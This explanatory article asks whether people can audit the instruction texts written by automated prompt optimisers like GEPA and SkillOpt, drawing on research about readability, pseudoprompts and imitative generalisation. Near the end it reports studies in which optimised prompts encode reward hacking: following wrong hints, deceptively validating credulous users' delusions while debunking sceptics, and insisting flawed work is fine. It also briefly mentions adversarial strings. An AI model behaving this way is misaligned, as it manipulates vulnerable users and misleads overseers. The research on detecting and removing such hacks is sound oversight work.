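# Can people audit the instructions that automated optimisers write for AI models?

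## What the optimiser writes, and what an audit would have to show

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a great deal of text, to continue whatever text it receives. What it learned is stored in billions of numbers called weights. People who use such a model usually leave the weights unchanged and write instructions instead. These can be a system prompt, which precedes every request, or a longer document of rules and procedures that the model receives before it starts. Prompt optimisation automates that writing. A search program tests successive versions of the instructions on a set of examples and keeps the one that scores best. In recent methods, a second language model drafts each new version.

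The optimiser produces a file of ordinary sentences, often a page or two long, and it may do so without anyone at the company that deploys the file writing a word. The file looks far easier to inspect than a changed set of weights, and some people who build these optimisers give that as a reason to use them. How much an inspection could establish depends on how the sentences were produced and what the inspector wants to conclude from them.

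### The parts of the loop

The task model carries out the task under the instructions, and its weights stay fixed. The optimiser model reads what the task model did and rewrites the instructions. The optimiser is often the stronger model, but Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, used one nine-billion-parameter model in both roles. A scoring function connects the two models. It takes an output and returns a number, usually between 0 and 1, sometimes with a written comment.

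*Prompt Optimizing with GEPA* is a tutorial for DSPy, a framework for building systems out of language models. In it, a small OpenAI model writes haiku. The simplest version of the scoring function gives a poem 0 if it names its season outright, and returns a comment explaining why. The full version also counts lines and syllables and checks tense, adjectives and articles. A larger model, used as the optimiser, expanded a one-sentence instruction to write a classical haiku into a document with ranked success criteria, style requirements and a list of common failures. The small model's score rose from 78.1% to 90.1%.

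The examples come in separate sets. The optimiser model learns from training examples. The development set serves to choose between candidate texts, and the held-out set stays out of the search altogether and serves only to test the text that won. (Authors have various names for the development set, among them validation set, selection split and calibration set.)

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, state the problem formally. Write π for the instruction text, θ for the weights, x for a task, m for whatever the scorer needs in order to judge the result (the right answer, say, or a set of software tests), Φ for the whole system and μ for the score. The search looks for the π that maximises

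E[ μ( Φ(x; π, θ), m ) ]

within a fixed budget of runs, where E stands for the average over all the tasks the system might meet. In prompt optimisation θ does not move. Nobody can compute that average, of course. What the search has to go on is the average over the development set, which held between 45 and 300 examples in Agrawal and colleagues' main experiments.

### One round of GEPA

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, keeps a pool of candidate prompts that begins with a single seed. One of its test tasks makes a convenient example. A trusted model has to rewrite a user's request so that a more powerful external model can help without learning anything private about the user. The score combines the quality of the answer with the amount of personal information that leaked. A round goes like this:

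1. The program chooses a parent prompt from the pool.
2. The task model works through a small batch of training requests under the parent, three of them in these experiments. The program saves the full transcripts, the scores and any comments, which here give the separate figures for quality and leakage.
3. The optimiser model reads the parent prompt together with all this material and tries to attribute the successes and failures to parts of the prompt.
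4. It proposes a rewritten prompt.
5. The task model repeats the same three requests under the new prompt. If the average score does not improve, the program throws the new prompt away. If it does, the task model runs the whole development set under it, and the prompt joins the pool.

When the budget runs out, the program returns the candidate with the highest average on the development set.

GEPA is unusual in how it chooses the parent in step 1. A search that always takes the best prompt so far tends to keep refining one idea until the budget runs out. GEPA instead notes which candidates hold the top score on each development example. It drops any candidate if another scores at least as well on every example and better on at least one. The remaining candidates form the Pareto front, and GEPA draws a parent from them with odds proportional to the number of examples on which each holds the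 top score. Suppose there are three development examples, and prompt A scores 1, 1, 0 on them, prompt B scores 0, 0, 1 and prompt C scores 0, 1, 0. C is dropped because A is never worse and is better on the first example. A leads on two examples and B on one, so A becomes the parent two times in three. B's average score is half of A's, but B remains a candidate because it solves an example that A does not.

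On the privacy task, the seed prompt was a couple of lines long and scored 82.26 out of 100. Later versions in the lineage that led to the best prompt scored 90.99, 94.44 and 94.67, and each is a page or more of instructions under headings. They require the task model to generalise names and dates, to make clear that a fictional character is fictional, and to write "a client" where the user named a company.

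### How SkillOpt differs

*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) optimises a skill, which is a document of procedures for an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, often with tools). It keeps one current document rather than a pool of candidates. The task model runs a batch of tasks, 40 by default. The optimiser model then analyses failures and successes separately, in groups of eight, because a fix drawn from a single transcript tends to be anecdotal. It proposes edits that add, delete or replace a passage. It then merges these edits, giving priority to those that correct failures, ranks them, and applies at most four per step at first and at most two towards the end.

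The task model then runs the development set under the edited document, and the program keeps the edits only if the score is strictly higher than the current one. Rejected edits go into a list with the drop in score that they caused, and the optimiser model receives that list for the rest of the current pass through the data. From the second pass on, the program also runs the same 20 tasks under the previous document and the new one, and the optimiser model distils the comparison into a section of the skill that ordinary edits cannot change. The optimiser model also keeps notes for its own later use on which sorts of edit help and which do harm, but these notes are not distributed with the skill.

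In each of the six skills that Yang and colleagues describe in detail, only one to four edits survived this process, and the finished documents run from 379 to 1,995 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). SkillOpt logs what happens to every edit, so an inspector could work out where each passage came from. GEPA may rewrite a whole prompt at once, and its closest equivalent to this log is a family tree of candidates. Neither record assures an inspector that an edit serves a benign purpose. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) points out that SkillOpt's gate checks only the score, so it can accept an edit that helps with a malicious objective if the score counts success at that objective.

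Both methods belong to a short line of work, which Zhou and Cheng summarise. APE, from 2022, had a language model guess instructions from worked examples and kept those that scored highest. OPRO, a year later, showed the model its earlier prompts with their scores and asked for a better one. ProTeGi, also from 2023, had the model criticise a prompt's failures on particular examples and edit the prompt accordingly, and TextGrad (2024) passed such criticism back through systems with several components. Optimisers were given progressively more information, up to the full transcripts that GEPA uses. The prompts they wrote also became more like text someone might hope to audit. According to Agrawal and colleagues, earlier instruction optimisers gained mainly by putting near-copies of examples into the prompt, while GEPA's prompts often consist of detailed declarative instructions.

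### Scores that rise and fall

Score change across a series of texts is non-monotone if the score rises at some steps and falls at others. The series may come from someone adding instructions to a text one at a time, or from the search moving from one candidate to the next. The term also covers a single text whose score improves on the development set and gets worse on the held-out set.

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs one GEPA run on competition mathematics. The score combined correctness, answer format and whether the call completed. On 100 development problems, the seed prompt scored 0.859. A rewrite with instructions to give only the boxed final answer, using exact values instead of decimals, scored 0.8675. Its successor added a convention for multiple-choice answers and subject-matter reminders,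 and scored 0.9185. Two other proposals failed on their small batches and were not tested on the full development set. A last one scored 0.912, below the best, but stayed on the Pareto front because it did better on some problems.

Additions can do much more damage than that. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 questions about office documents, it got 50.0% right with no skill and 20.4% with a skill that a language model had written in one go. Development scores can also be misleading. In one of Giummarra and colleagues' SkillOpt runs, a large gain on the development set turned into a loss on held-out questions.

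Summaries of a search easily hide such reversals, because both optimisers keep the best text so far, and the best score so far cannot fall. In that same SkillOpt run, 19 of the 20 candidate edits failed to raise the score, but the record of accepted versions shows only the one that did. A reversal may occur because the last instruction added is bad, because it is harmless alone but clashes with an existing one, or because the development set is too small to tell two good texts apart.

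### Three readers

The optimiser model has the transcripts available when it reads and revises the text. In SkillOpt it also has the list of rejected edits and its own notes. Someone who receives only the finished file has none of this material.

The optimiser writes its text for the task model to act on. SkillOpt's prompt for the protected section requires the optimiser model to address the task model directly, on the pattern "When you encounter X, always do Y." In their prompt, Agrawal and colleagues refer to an "assistant" and ask for the new instructions to include every niche fact about the task, since the assistant may not have access to those facts later.

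The third reader is a person who inspects the file. Neither prompt contains an instruction to write text that a human reviewer could follow, and the scoring functions do not reward it, so the search favours a clearer sentence only if the task model does better with it. DSPy presents much the same fact as a convenience. Users need not know which prompt tricks work on a given model, because the optimiser finds them, and the same program will end up with different instructions for a different model. The text can still be clear to a person, as a by-product of the search for higher scores. Yang and colleagues say that SkillOpt's rules read like those a thoughtful practitioner might write after a day with the benchmark.

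### What there is to audit, and how far an audit could go

A policy specifies what to do in each situation, and an optimiser can produce one as prose, a program or weights. One of SkillOpt's rules for spreadsheet tasks shows how much the form matters. It requires the agent to calculate results itself and enter them as fixed values instead of Excel formulas, even when the request mentions formulas, because the benchmark's grader reads cell values.

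In prose, the rule is a sentence, and its effect depends on how the task model interprets it. As a program, it would be a function that overwrites each formula with its value before the file is saved, and the programming language determines what that function does. Reinforcement learning could also train the habit directly into the weights, which would leave an inspector no sentence to look for. GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that Agrawal and colleagues compare with GEPA, adjusted a model's weights over 24,000 runs per task.

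An audit can stop at any of three levels, and the spreadsheet rule illustrates all three. The first is reading the rule and understanding what it says. The reader learns that the model will return workbooks with numbers where there might have been formulas. She may also realise that the figures won't update when somebody changes an input, which the score doesn't measure.

To check whether the task model follows the rule, the inspector gives it a few dozen workbooks, once with the rule and once without it, and opens the saved files to see whether the target cells hold constants. The inspector also checks what the model does when a user insists on a live formula. The runs without the rule are needed because the model might write constants anyway.

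Certifying means making a bounded claim about behaviour on new inputs, such as that this version of the model leaves a formula in the target range in fewer than one in a hundred tasks on workbooks of a given kind. To support that claim at 95% confidence, an inspector would need to test at least roughly 300 workbooks drawn at random from that kind and find no violations. If the true rate were one in a hundred, a sample of 300 would still show no violations about 5% of the time. The claim covers only that kind of workbook and that version of the model, and the certificate does not establish whether fixed values were a good idea.

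### The argument for auditability

Yang and colleagues argue in half a sentence that developers can optimise a skill once, audit it as text and reuse it across models and tasks. If "audit" means reading, checking and certifying the skill, the argument depends on at least seven premises.

1. People can read the text. A competent person can follow its sentences and terms, and it is short enough to get through.
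2. The text contains what was learned. Since the weights stay fixed, whatever the search changed must have entered through the text. The premise asks for more than that: the new behaviour has to be stated on the page, and not merely set off by it.
3. The model acts on the ordinary meaning of the text. What a competent speaker would take a sentence to require is what the task model does when the sentence is in its instructions.
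4. An inspector can trace the effect of each instruction. The usual method is ablation, which means removing one part of the text and measuring the score again.
5. The measured gain is real. It reflects better work on the task, and neither luck in picking the best of many candidates nor reward hacking, in which the score rises through a flaw in the scoring function.
6. A reader notices bad instructions. If the text contains something harmful or mistaken, a person who looks for it will find it in the time available.
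7. A passed check tells us about new inputs. The cases that the inspector tried resemble those that the system will meet closely enough to support a claim about them.

If all seven hold, a person with the file and a finite number of tests can say what the instructions make the system do and vouch for it within stated limits.

An inspector can still do much when some of these premises fail. If nobody can trace the effect of single instructions, she can test the text as a whole, though she won't know which line to remove when a test goes wrong. If the gain turns out to be luck, the text may be useless but still easy to understand. It is more serious if the words don't carry their ordinary meaning, because even a careful reader will then predict the wrong behaviour, or if the text is incomplete, because she will never read what is missing.

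A more modest version of the argument is only that optimised text is easier to audit than optimised weights. That could be true even if several of the premises are weak. It would give a developer a reason to prefer prompt optimisation to reinforcement learning where both work, but it would not justify approving a particular file. Approval requires the full argument, including the premise about new inputs, and the model can change as well as the inputs. DSPy warns its users that phrasing that works on today's model can stop working when the provider updates it next month.

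## Whether the text is readable

The first premise is that a competent person can follow the text and read all of it. This is the easiest premise to test because the reader needs only the file. Text can be readable in this sense even if the reader doesn't know why it raises the score. For example, someone who has never heard of the benchmark's grader can understand SkillOpt's rule about entering fixed values in spreadsheets, even though the rule helps because of the grader.

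Optimisers can also produce text that people can't understand. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used a program to search for words that would make a language model name the position an athlete plays. The result was the athlete's name followed by "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive". Most of these tokens relate to sport, so it is easy to guess why they push the model towards a playing position. But the string contains no instruction, so nobody could check whether a model complies with it. Researchers use the term "pseudoprompts" for strings that steer a model but are unintelligible to people.

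### Searching one token at a time

Another of AutoPrompt's tasks was to decide whether a film review is positive. The program adds a few tokens and a blank after each review, and the model fills in the blank. Certain words in the blank count as a positive verdict and others as a negative one. The program chooses the added tokens by using gradients to estimate how swapping one token for another would change the probability of the correct verdict. It shortlists the most promising replacements from the whole vocabulary, tries them on a batch of reviews, keeps the best and repeats. For a model called RoBERTa, it produced "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", and RoBERTa then classified 91.4% of the test reviews correctly. With "this movie was", a phrase the researchers wrote themselves, RoBERTa classified 85.2% correctly.

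The strange words may not explain all of the improvement over the hand-written version. The program also picked the words that counted as verdicts, and it could use several for each side, while the hand-written version had only "fantastic" and "terrible". In a separate comparison, RoBERTa's accuracy rose by about ten points when Shin and colleagues went from one verdict word per side to three.

If the objective contains only the score, a search like this will usually end up with gibberish, because unreadable strings far outnumber readable ones. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ strings of five tokens, and hardly any of them are English. Many very different strings lead a model to the same output, so a jumble can score as well as a sentence, and the objective then treats the two as equally good.

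In *RLPrompt*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) got much the same result without gradients from the task model. They used reinforcement learning to train a small network to choose a prompt's tokens one at a time, and based the reward on how well the task model then did. One prompt the network learned for turning negative reviews into positive ones was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either".

Deng and colleagues tested whether a string like that exploits a quirk of a single model by moving prompts between RoBERTa and GPT-2 models of several sizes. The prompts kept a good part of their effect. They did as well or better when moved to a larger model, but often did much worse when moved to a smaller one. In the review-rewriting task, the learned prompts beat random tokens on every model. So the models seem to share whatever makes these strings work, even if people don't share it. Hand-written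 prompts did worse than the learned ones on the smallest GPT-2 models but generally beat transferred ones on the two largest. That may mean ordinary language becomes more competitive as models improve, though the largest model in the test had only 1.5 billion parameters.

Some of the tokens made sense individually. "Absolutely" and "downright" often appeared in prompts for judging reviews, and a single "Absolutely" after the review gave 91.7% accuracy with RoBERTa and 87.8% with GPT-2. Writing the word twice reduced these figures to 89.2% and 72.3%. "Absolutely Absolutely" is easy to read, but a reader could not tell from the text that the second word would lower GPT-2's accuracy by about 15 points.

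Attackers can use similar gradient searches to build adversarial strings, which look like noise and push a model towards an output the attacker chose.

### Adding a prior over prompts

Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, trace pseudoprompts to the objective and propose a different one. Their task is to reconstruct a question from its answer. Write a for the answer and q for a candidate question. The usual search looks for the q that minimises

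−log P(a | q)

which is the same as making the answer as probable as possible. They minimise

−log P(a | q) − log P(q)

where P(q) is the probability that a language model would produce q as a piece of text, before anyone mentions the answer. In Bayesian terms P(q) is a prior. Bayes' rule makes P(q | a) proportional to P(a | q) × P(q), so the new objective is lowest for the question that is most probable given the answer.

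An example with invented numbers shows how much difference the second term makes. Suppose a jumbled pseudoprompt gives the answer a probability of 0.9 and has a prior probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, while a normal question gives the answer 0.3 and has a prior of 10⁻¹². Scores are negative natural logarithms, so lower is better. The pseudoprompt scores better on the first objective (0.1 against 1.2) but much worse on the second (92.2 against 28.8). To match the question on the second objective, it would have to make the answer about 10²⁸ times more probable than the question does, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1.

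Instead of looking for the single best question, Nando Tezoh and colleagues draw samples from P(q | a) with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard way of sampling from a distribution that is hard to compute directly:

1. A "reverse" model drafts a question. This is a Llama model with one billion parameters, fine-tuned on question-and-answer pairs with all the tokens in reverse order, so that it starts from the answer and writes the question backwards.
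2. The program proposes a small edit. It replaces one or two tokens with probability 0.6, and deletes or inserts a single token with probability 0.2 each. A language model supplies any new token, based on the words before it or, in a variant, on the words after it and the answer.
3. The program compares the edited question q′ with the current one and accepts the edit with probability

 min( 1, π(q′) Q(q | q′) / π(q) Q(q′ | q) )

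 where π(q) is P(a | q) × P(q), and Q(q′ | q) is the chance of proposing q′ from q.
4. It repeats this many times and keeps the last question.

If an edit and its reversal are equally likely to be proposed, the program always accepts an edit that makes the question more probable, and accepts one that makes it a tenth as probable one time in ten. This lets the chain move away from a mediocre question by passing through a worse one. The Q terms correct for edits that are easier to propose than to undo. Late in the run, the chains accepted only about 2% of proposals.

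Nando Tezoh and colleagues used 371 questions from a public set to compare their samples with the results of three gradient searches and with the questions people had originally asked. Their samples were the most fluent of the machine-made prompts, and made the target answer slightly less probable than the human questions did. The gradient search without a prior made the answer more probable than the human questions did, but its prompts had almost no fluency. A language model judged the sampled question the most plausible in 329 of the 371 cases. It mostly gave the samples 0.9 or more for grammar, while the other methods' scores clustered around 0.4 to 0.5.

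No people rated the prompts, though, and the judge's instructions named the competing methods. The sampler also had an advantage in the judged comparison because it began from a fluent draft, while the gradient searches began from random tokens. One of those searches included the prior in its objective and still produced gibberish. When it also started from the reverse model's draft, it came close to the sampler on both fluency and the probability of the answer. A prior in the objective apparently helps little if the search starts from random tokens and can't reach fluent text from there.

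Making the prompts more fluent sometimes stopped them from eliciting the right answer. For a question about the names of the two sides in the First World War, the sampler produced "was the and fought in ww1 together too?", which is barely English and elicited "France". A more fluent prompt, about the "most racing drivers worldwide today", elicited Lewis Hamilton when the target was Sebastian Vettel. These questions have one answer each, but a system prompt has to work across thousands of different inputs, which Nando Tezoh and colleagues did not test.

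### Why language models usually write fluent instructions

GEPA and SkillOpt produce prompts in ordinary English even though their objectives have no term for the prior, P(q). This is probably because the optimiser model writes the candidate prompts. It learned from human text which words tend to follow which, so it rarely proposes gibberish. The prior therefore acts through the proposals instead of the objective.

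The search can still select an odd phrase that happens to score well. Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) point out in *PrefPO* that two earlier optimisers built on language models, OPRO and Promptbreeder, found unintuitive phrases that raised scores but gave developers little to build on.

A bigger change would be to train the optimiser model itself on the score alone. At present its weights stay fixed during the search, so its writing habits do too. Training would reinforce any change in those habits that produced higher-scoring prompts, whether or not people could understand them. RLPrompt gives some idea of what might happen, because its prompt writer was also a language model. Deng and colleagues froze a version of GPT-2 with 82 million parameters, added about 3 million trainable ones and trained those on reward. The trained model produced the gibberish above. This is weak evidence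 about today's optimisers, which are much larger and write pages instead of five tokens. Still, an inspector would want to know whether the developer trained the optimiser model and what the reward was. Singhal and colleagues suggest training future optimisers with a reward that covers the quality of the prompt as well as performance on the task.

### Long, repetitive and full of special cases

Fluent text can also be hard to follow. Agrawal and colleagues print a prompt from a system that answers questions using two rounds of document search. The seed prompt was nine words long and told the model to produce a search query from the question and a summary of the first round. GEPA's version runs to more than 400 words even with passages cut. Each sentence is clear, but the central idea, that the second query should look for what the first round missed, appears at least six times in different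 words, under headings such as "Purpose and Context" and "Practical Strategy". The model is told in one place not to merely paraphrase the original question, in another not to include it, and in a third to keep relevant context from it, so a reader has to decide whether these are three rules or one.

The same prompt contains a special case about a small civil parish and gives a query about the population of the Madeira archipelago in 2011 as the ideal answer. This case illustrates the general advice to look for the wider region. In a longer prompt, a reader may not be able to tell whether such a passage is an illustration or a rule that applies only to parishes.

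MIPROv2, the optimiser that Agrawal and colleagues treat as the leading alternative, searches for the best combination of instructions and worked examples. Each example may be easy to read, but the reader has to infer what the model is supposed to take from it.

Singhal and colleagues have tried to measure this under the name "prompt hygiene". They count characters and repeated three-word sequences, and measure overlap with the original prompt. A language model also rates each prompt from 0 to 2 for readability, for how well it specifies the task and for how easy it would be to maintain. People rate a small sample of the prompts in the same way.

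Their own optimiser, PrefPO, takes two prompts from a pool and runs both. A language model compares the outputs against a written description of what is wanted, without seeing the prompts. A second model call then uses that comparison to rewrite the losing prompt. On nine reasoning tasks, 34% of the text in MIPROv2's prompts was repetitive, compared with 1.4% in PrefPO's. TextGrad's prompts reached about 10,000 characters.

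A second test used 148 requests with constraints that a program can check, such as a minimum number of sentences. GPT-4o, the task model, had failed each request at least once in 20 attempts. The optimisers rewrote each request separately. In the PrefPO-Minimal variant, the optimiser model is instructed to change as little as possible.

| | TextGrad | PrefPO | PrefPO-Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length compared with the original request | 14.7 times | 4.7 times | 2.2 times |
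| Increase in share of repetitive text | 11.7 points | 4.4 points | 1.2 points |
| Rating by a language model, out of 6 | 2.76 | 5.16 | 5.26 |
| Requests passed in all 20 runs | 84.5% (± 5.7) | 82.4% (± 6.1) | 75.7% (± 7.1) |

The paper's introduction describes the growth factor of 14.7 as an upper limit, but in the results it is an average with a wide spread, so some prompts must have grown much more. The prompts tested were single requests, and a system prompt that covers a whole task might grow by a different factor. The extra length was not always necessary. For one request, TextGrad's version had 4,002 characters, PrefPO's had 350 and PrefPO-Minimal's had 302, and all three passed every time.

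The ratings are weaker evidence than the counts. Sixteen researchers and engineers at Distyl AI, where Singhal and colleagues work, rated prompts for ten of the requests and gave PrefPO 3.53 out of 6 and TextGrad 2.60. Their agreement with one another was only 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The language model was very consistent with itself, but its ratings correlated only modestly with theirs (0.36). If people disagree this much about whether a short prompt is readable, a language model's ratings can't establish whether it is, and neither set of ratings shows whether a tired reviewer would get through 10,000 characters.

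### What readability costs

If readable prompts scored much worse, developers would be under pressure to give them up. The largest measured drop in score comes from RLPrompt. Deng and colleagues repeated their search with a fluency constraint, which limited the prompt writer to the 20 tokens that GPT-2 ranked as most likely to come next. One of the resulting prompts was "I love my life (". The constrained prompts scored 46 to 47 out of 100 on a combined measure of content, style and fluency in the rewritten reviews, while the unconstrained ones scored 59 to 63.

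Much of this large loss may be due to the length limit. One of three hand-written prompts scored 62.3, and it said in plain English that a more positive rewrite of the text would follow. The search had only five tokens, too few for a sentence like that. A prompt can also be fluent without being readable. "I love my life" uses ordinary words, but as an instruction for rewriting restaurant reviews it is about as uninformative as the gibberish.

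Challagundla, Behl and colleagues (2025), in *SI-Agent*, included a readability rating in the feedback to their optimiser model. They compared the resulting prompts with soft prompts, which are lists of numbers tuned directly using gradients. The readable prompts scored lower than the soft prompts, by 2.6 points on school mathematics, 4.4 on programming and 5.6 on questions that require several documents. They scored slightly higher than prompts from two older optimisers that also write in words. Challagundla and colleagues report no error bars, and they give no figures for the most relevant comparison here, between the same optimiser with and without the readability rating. Part of their readability measure is a formula based on sentence and word length, and short, simple sentences would score well on it even if they contradicted each other.

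PrefPO gives the best comparison with a current type of optimiser. Its average accuracy across the nine reasoning tasks was 87.5%, against 87.3% for MIPROv2, 87.0% for GEPA and 85.0% for TextGrad, so its shorter and less repetitive prompts did not reduce accuracy there. On the 148 requests it scored 2.1 points below TextGrad, with prompts about a third as long. Instructing PrefPO to make minimal changes lowered its score by another 6.7 points, although the margins of error overlap and the measure is strict, counting a request as failed if even one of 20 runs fails. The average share of runs passed fell by 2.8 points. The prompts became less than half as long, but the language model's rating barely changed.

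## Whether the text contains everything that was learned

A short, clear prompt can still leave out the behaviour that an inspector most needs to know about. The second premise is that the prompt does not omit this behaviour. One argument for the premise is that the task model's weights stay fixed, so any change in its behaviour must come from the new text.

Researchers have made similar arguments since at least 2023, when *Black-Box Prompt Optimization* described a system that rewrites users' requests before a model answers them. The researchers considered it easier to interpret than PPO and DPO, which train a model's weights, because they could compare each request before and after the rewrite. In 500 samples, they found four common changes: the system asked for explanations or reasoning steps, filled out vague requests, added hints, and added wording about safety. But each comparison showed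 only the changes to one request, so the researchers had to infer the system's general patterns from hundreds of comparisons. GEPA and SkillOpt write general instructions, so an inspector might hope to find such patterns stated in the text.

A text can change a model's behaviour without describing the change. If someone adds "You are a pirate" to a system prompt, the model may start to mention treasure, mangle its grammar and call the user a landlubber. These details come from what the model learned about pirates during training, and a person can predict most of them because she has read similar stories. So whether people can audit an instruction by reading it depends on whether they fill in the unstated parts the same way the model does.

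### Scoring a text by what people can do with it

An older proposal, imitative generalisation, would build human understanding into the search. Paul Christiano proposed it in 2020 under the name "learning the prior", and *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (Barnes, 2021) explains a simplified version.

Barnes's example is a program that recognises dog breeds. In the labelled photographs, D, every husky stands on snow. In the photographs it must label later, D′, some huskies stand on grass. A neural network trained on D may learn that white pixels in the bottom half of the picture mean "husky", since that rule fits D perfectly. People would find the rule absurd even if they had never heard of huskies. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Christiano blames failures like this on the network's "wrong universal prior", a preference for simple fits that does not match what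 people believe.

Imitative generalisation therefore searches for a text z, which here would be a set of instructions for labelling dogs. It looks for the z that maximises

log P_H(z) + Σ log P_H(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the photographs x and labels y in D. P_H(z) is how plausible people find the instructions on their face. P_H(y | x, z) is the probability that someone who accepts the instructions would give photograph x the label y. A text about white pixels and a text about large, fluffy, wolf-like dogs get the same sum, because both fit D. The first term decides between them, and it favours the wolf-like dog.

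People can't judge every candidate text in a long search, so one model learns to imitate their judgements of plausibility and another learns to imitate their labelling. When the search ends, people use the winning text to label a sample of D′, and a further model learns to imitate those labels.

This objective has the same form as the one in *BayesPrompt*, but language models supplied both terms there. Here people, or models that imitate people, supply both, so a sentence can improve the fit only if it would help a person predict the labels. A phrase with some hidden effect on a language model would not improve the fit. Ordinary prompt optimisation lacks this protection because the task model interprets the text using whatever associations it picked up in training.

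Barnes calls imitative generalisation a research proposal rather than an algorithm, and most of the open problems concern the text. It might be too long for anyone to work through in a practical amount of time. Barnes hopes that a trustworthy model could read it and pick out the parts relevant to each question, but the people judging the text would then depend on that model. Searching over long texts is also hard because there is no gradient to follow.

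The biggest worry is that some knowledge may not fit into language at any reasonable length. Pictures are probably a much easier way to teach someone dog breeds than descriptions. Barnes imagines a blind person who has to label photographs using text alone. The text would have to cover the image pixel by pixel, with calculations to find the edges, and would be enormously long. People are at least good at vision, and it is much less clear how a text could convey what a model knows about protein folding.

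Barnes also considers replacing the text with a neural network whose parts carry written labels, such as "this neuron indicates dog ears". That would leave the low-level vision to the network. But the labels could be wrong. If somebody labelled the snow detector a husky detector, the network would do just as well on D, and only a person who noticed that ears and fur had no influence on the detector could reject the label.

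Today's optimisers write instructions short enough that length isn't a problem, but short texts can't contain much information. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a text of 2,000 tokens, about the length of a long SkillOpt document, holds at most about 31,000 bits, or 4 kilobytes, and fluent English holds far less. Such a short text can change a model's behaviour on a difficult task only because the model already has most of the knowledge the task requires. The text mostly selects and directs that knowledge.

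### Three rewards that pay for bad behaviour

The most direct test of the premise comes from Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*. They wanted to know whether prompt optimisation could expose reward hacking that is hard to see in a model trained by reinforcement learning. If an optimiser discovers that a hack pays, they reasoned, it has to write the hack down for the task model. They gave GEPA and reinforcement learning the same flawed rewards in three settings:

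- In Hinted MMLU, the model answers multiple-choice exam questions, and half of them come with a hint that points to a wrong answer. The reward pays for following the hint where there is one and for the correct answer otherwise.
- In Targeted Sycophancy, simulated users ask about false or speculative ideas. Notes from past conversations show that some of them follow AI advice uncritically and others are sceptical. The reward pays for agreeing with the trusting users, so the model gains by working out who is credulous and encouraging the delusions of those people only.
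- In Word Chain, the model links words through common phrases, such as ROCK to ROLL to DICE ("rock and roll", "roll the dice"), and then has to criticise its own chain. A language model grades the result and reads the criticism too. If the model admits a flaw, the grader may reject the link, so it pays to insist that everything is fine.

Developers often look for reward hacking by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Biddulph and Carroll list several weaknesses of this method. Some models answer without writing any reasoning, and some reasoning drifts into nonsense. A model may not need to write anything down to make a split-second choice, such as whether to flatter someone. The reasoning also appears one request at a time, so nobody can read all of a model's strategies in advance, and nobody can edit them directly.

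For each setting, the two researchers compared GEPA's prompts with trained models that hacked about as often. They checked whether the prompt described the hack and whether the trained model's chain of thought mentioned it. In all three settings, a clear majority of the prompts that caused frequent hacking also described the hack, while the trained models' reasoning mentioned it less consistently. Their forum account of the paper reports these results without figures.

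The settings favoured the prompts because Biddulph and Carroll picked tasks in which a model can hack without reasoning about it first, so they expected the reasoning to be a poor guide. The comparison is also uneven because a chain of thought deals with one request. A model answering a trusting user doesn't need to mention how it would treat a sceptical one, whereas a single system prompt has to cover both. Even with a clear majority, some prompts caused frequent hacking without describing it, and those would mislead an inspector.

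The description, where present, could be very plain. One prompt for Targeted Sycophancy tells the model to scan the user's history and sort the user into one of two types. "The Skeptic" consults doctors and lawyers and checks facts, and the model must debunk this user's suspicion as a delusion or a stress reaction. "The Believer" acts on advice without review, and the model must treat this user's suspicion as objectively true and back it with talk of surveillance and quantum mechanics. The models trained by reinforcement learning only sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they did not believe what they told users, and very rarely mentioned that they treated trusting users differently.

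Prompts written by GEPA also revealed an unplanned strategy in a study with a different purpose. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), teams of agents could get information through a designated query channel. Some optimised prompts instead gave the agents rules for predicting what they needed to know from features of the task they could already see, so they could succeed without relying on the channel. The researchers had kept the label for unsafe cases out of both the agents' observations and GEPA's feedback. They print the prompts as evidence of the policies the agents learned, and a reader who had assumed the agents relied on the channel could use the prompts to correct that assumption.

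### Deleting the hack from the prompt

If the text contains the hack, an editor should be able to remove it by deleting the instructions that describe unwanted behaviour and leaving the rest. Biddulph and Carroll call this sanitisation. In their experiments a language model did the deleting, but they think a person could do it carefully, since each optimisation run produces only one prompt.

Biddulph and Carroll distinguish the proxy reward, the flawed score that the search raised, from the true reward, which measures what they wanted. Sanitisation generally lowered the proxy reward, raised the true reward and reduced the rate of hacking. They found that the prompts generally included useful advice as well as the hack, such as how to find the best answer or structure a response, so deleting the hack didn't just return the model to where it started.

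They also developed an automatic method for shortening prompts by removing parts that do not contribute to the reward. Biddulph and Carroll describe these parts as distracting and unhelpful instructions that get in the way of interpretation. The shortened sycophancy prompt omits the rules about bold type, the fixed greeting and the sample answers. It keeps the two types of user and a line on how to answer each.

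The shortening method selects for reward, so it can cut sentences that would inform a reader. The short version omits the original prompt's explicit orders to "debunk" or "validate" the user's suspicion, presumably because the sample phrases for each type of user have the same effect. A reader can still easily work out the strategy here. In other cases, the method could cut a passage that is redundant for the model but would have explained the rest to a person.

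Biddulph and Carroll sanitised the short prompt as an illustration, though they did not combine shortening and sanitisation in their experiments. The two remaining instructions were to explain that there is no scientific evidence, citing psychology and stress, and to recommend something professional such as therapy. These instructions were originally for sceptical users, but with the user types removed, they apply to everyone. That suits a setting in which all users ask about false or speculative ideas, but a deployed assistant might give the same answer to someone whose suspicion was correct. Deleting one branch of a rule also changes the scope of the other, so a sanitised prompt needs to be tested again.

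In a few cases the language model deleted the main description of the hack but left phrases behind that still caused some of it. The rate of hacking fell in these cases, but not to zero. Biddulph and Carroll give three examples:

- Sample answers that show the hack can teach it to the model without any instruction to hack.
- In the multiple-choice setting, the hint was sometimes a fake Python script that appeared to grade the model against a particular answer. A prompt that called the model "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy that answer more often.
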